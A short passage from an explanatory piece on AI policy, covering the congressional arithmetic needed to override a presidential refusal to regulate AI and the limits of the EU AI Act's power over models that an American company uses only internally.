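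Trump was elected, so his refusal has a kind of legitimacy that a company's decision lacks, but it conflicts with what most Americans tell pollsters about AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the Democrats 56 seats in the next Senate and at least 259 in the House. If they all voted together, they would need 4 Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans. Wiblin thinks that would be pretty hard at today's level of concern, and suggests Congress add AI rules to bills that have to pass anyway.

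People outside the United States have no vote in any of this. The European Union's AI Act does let the European Commission order a company to restrict or withdraw a dangerous model from the European market. That power would protect Europeans from a harmful product, but it would do little about a model that an American company trained and used only internally.
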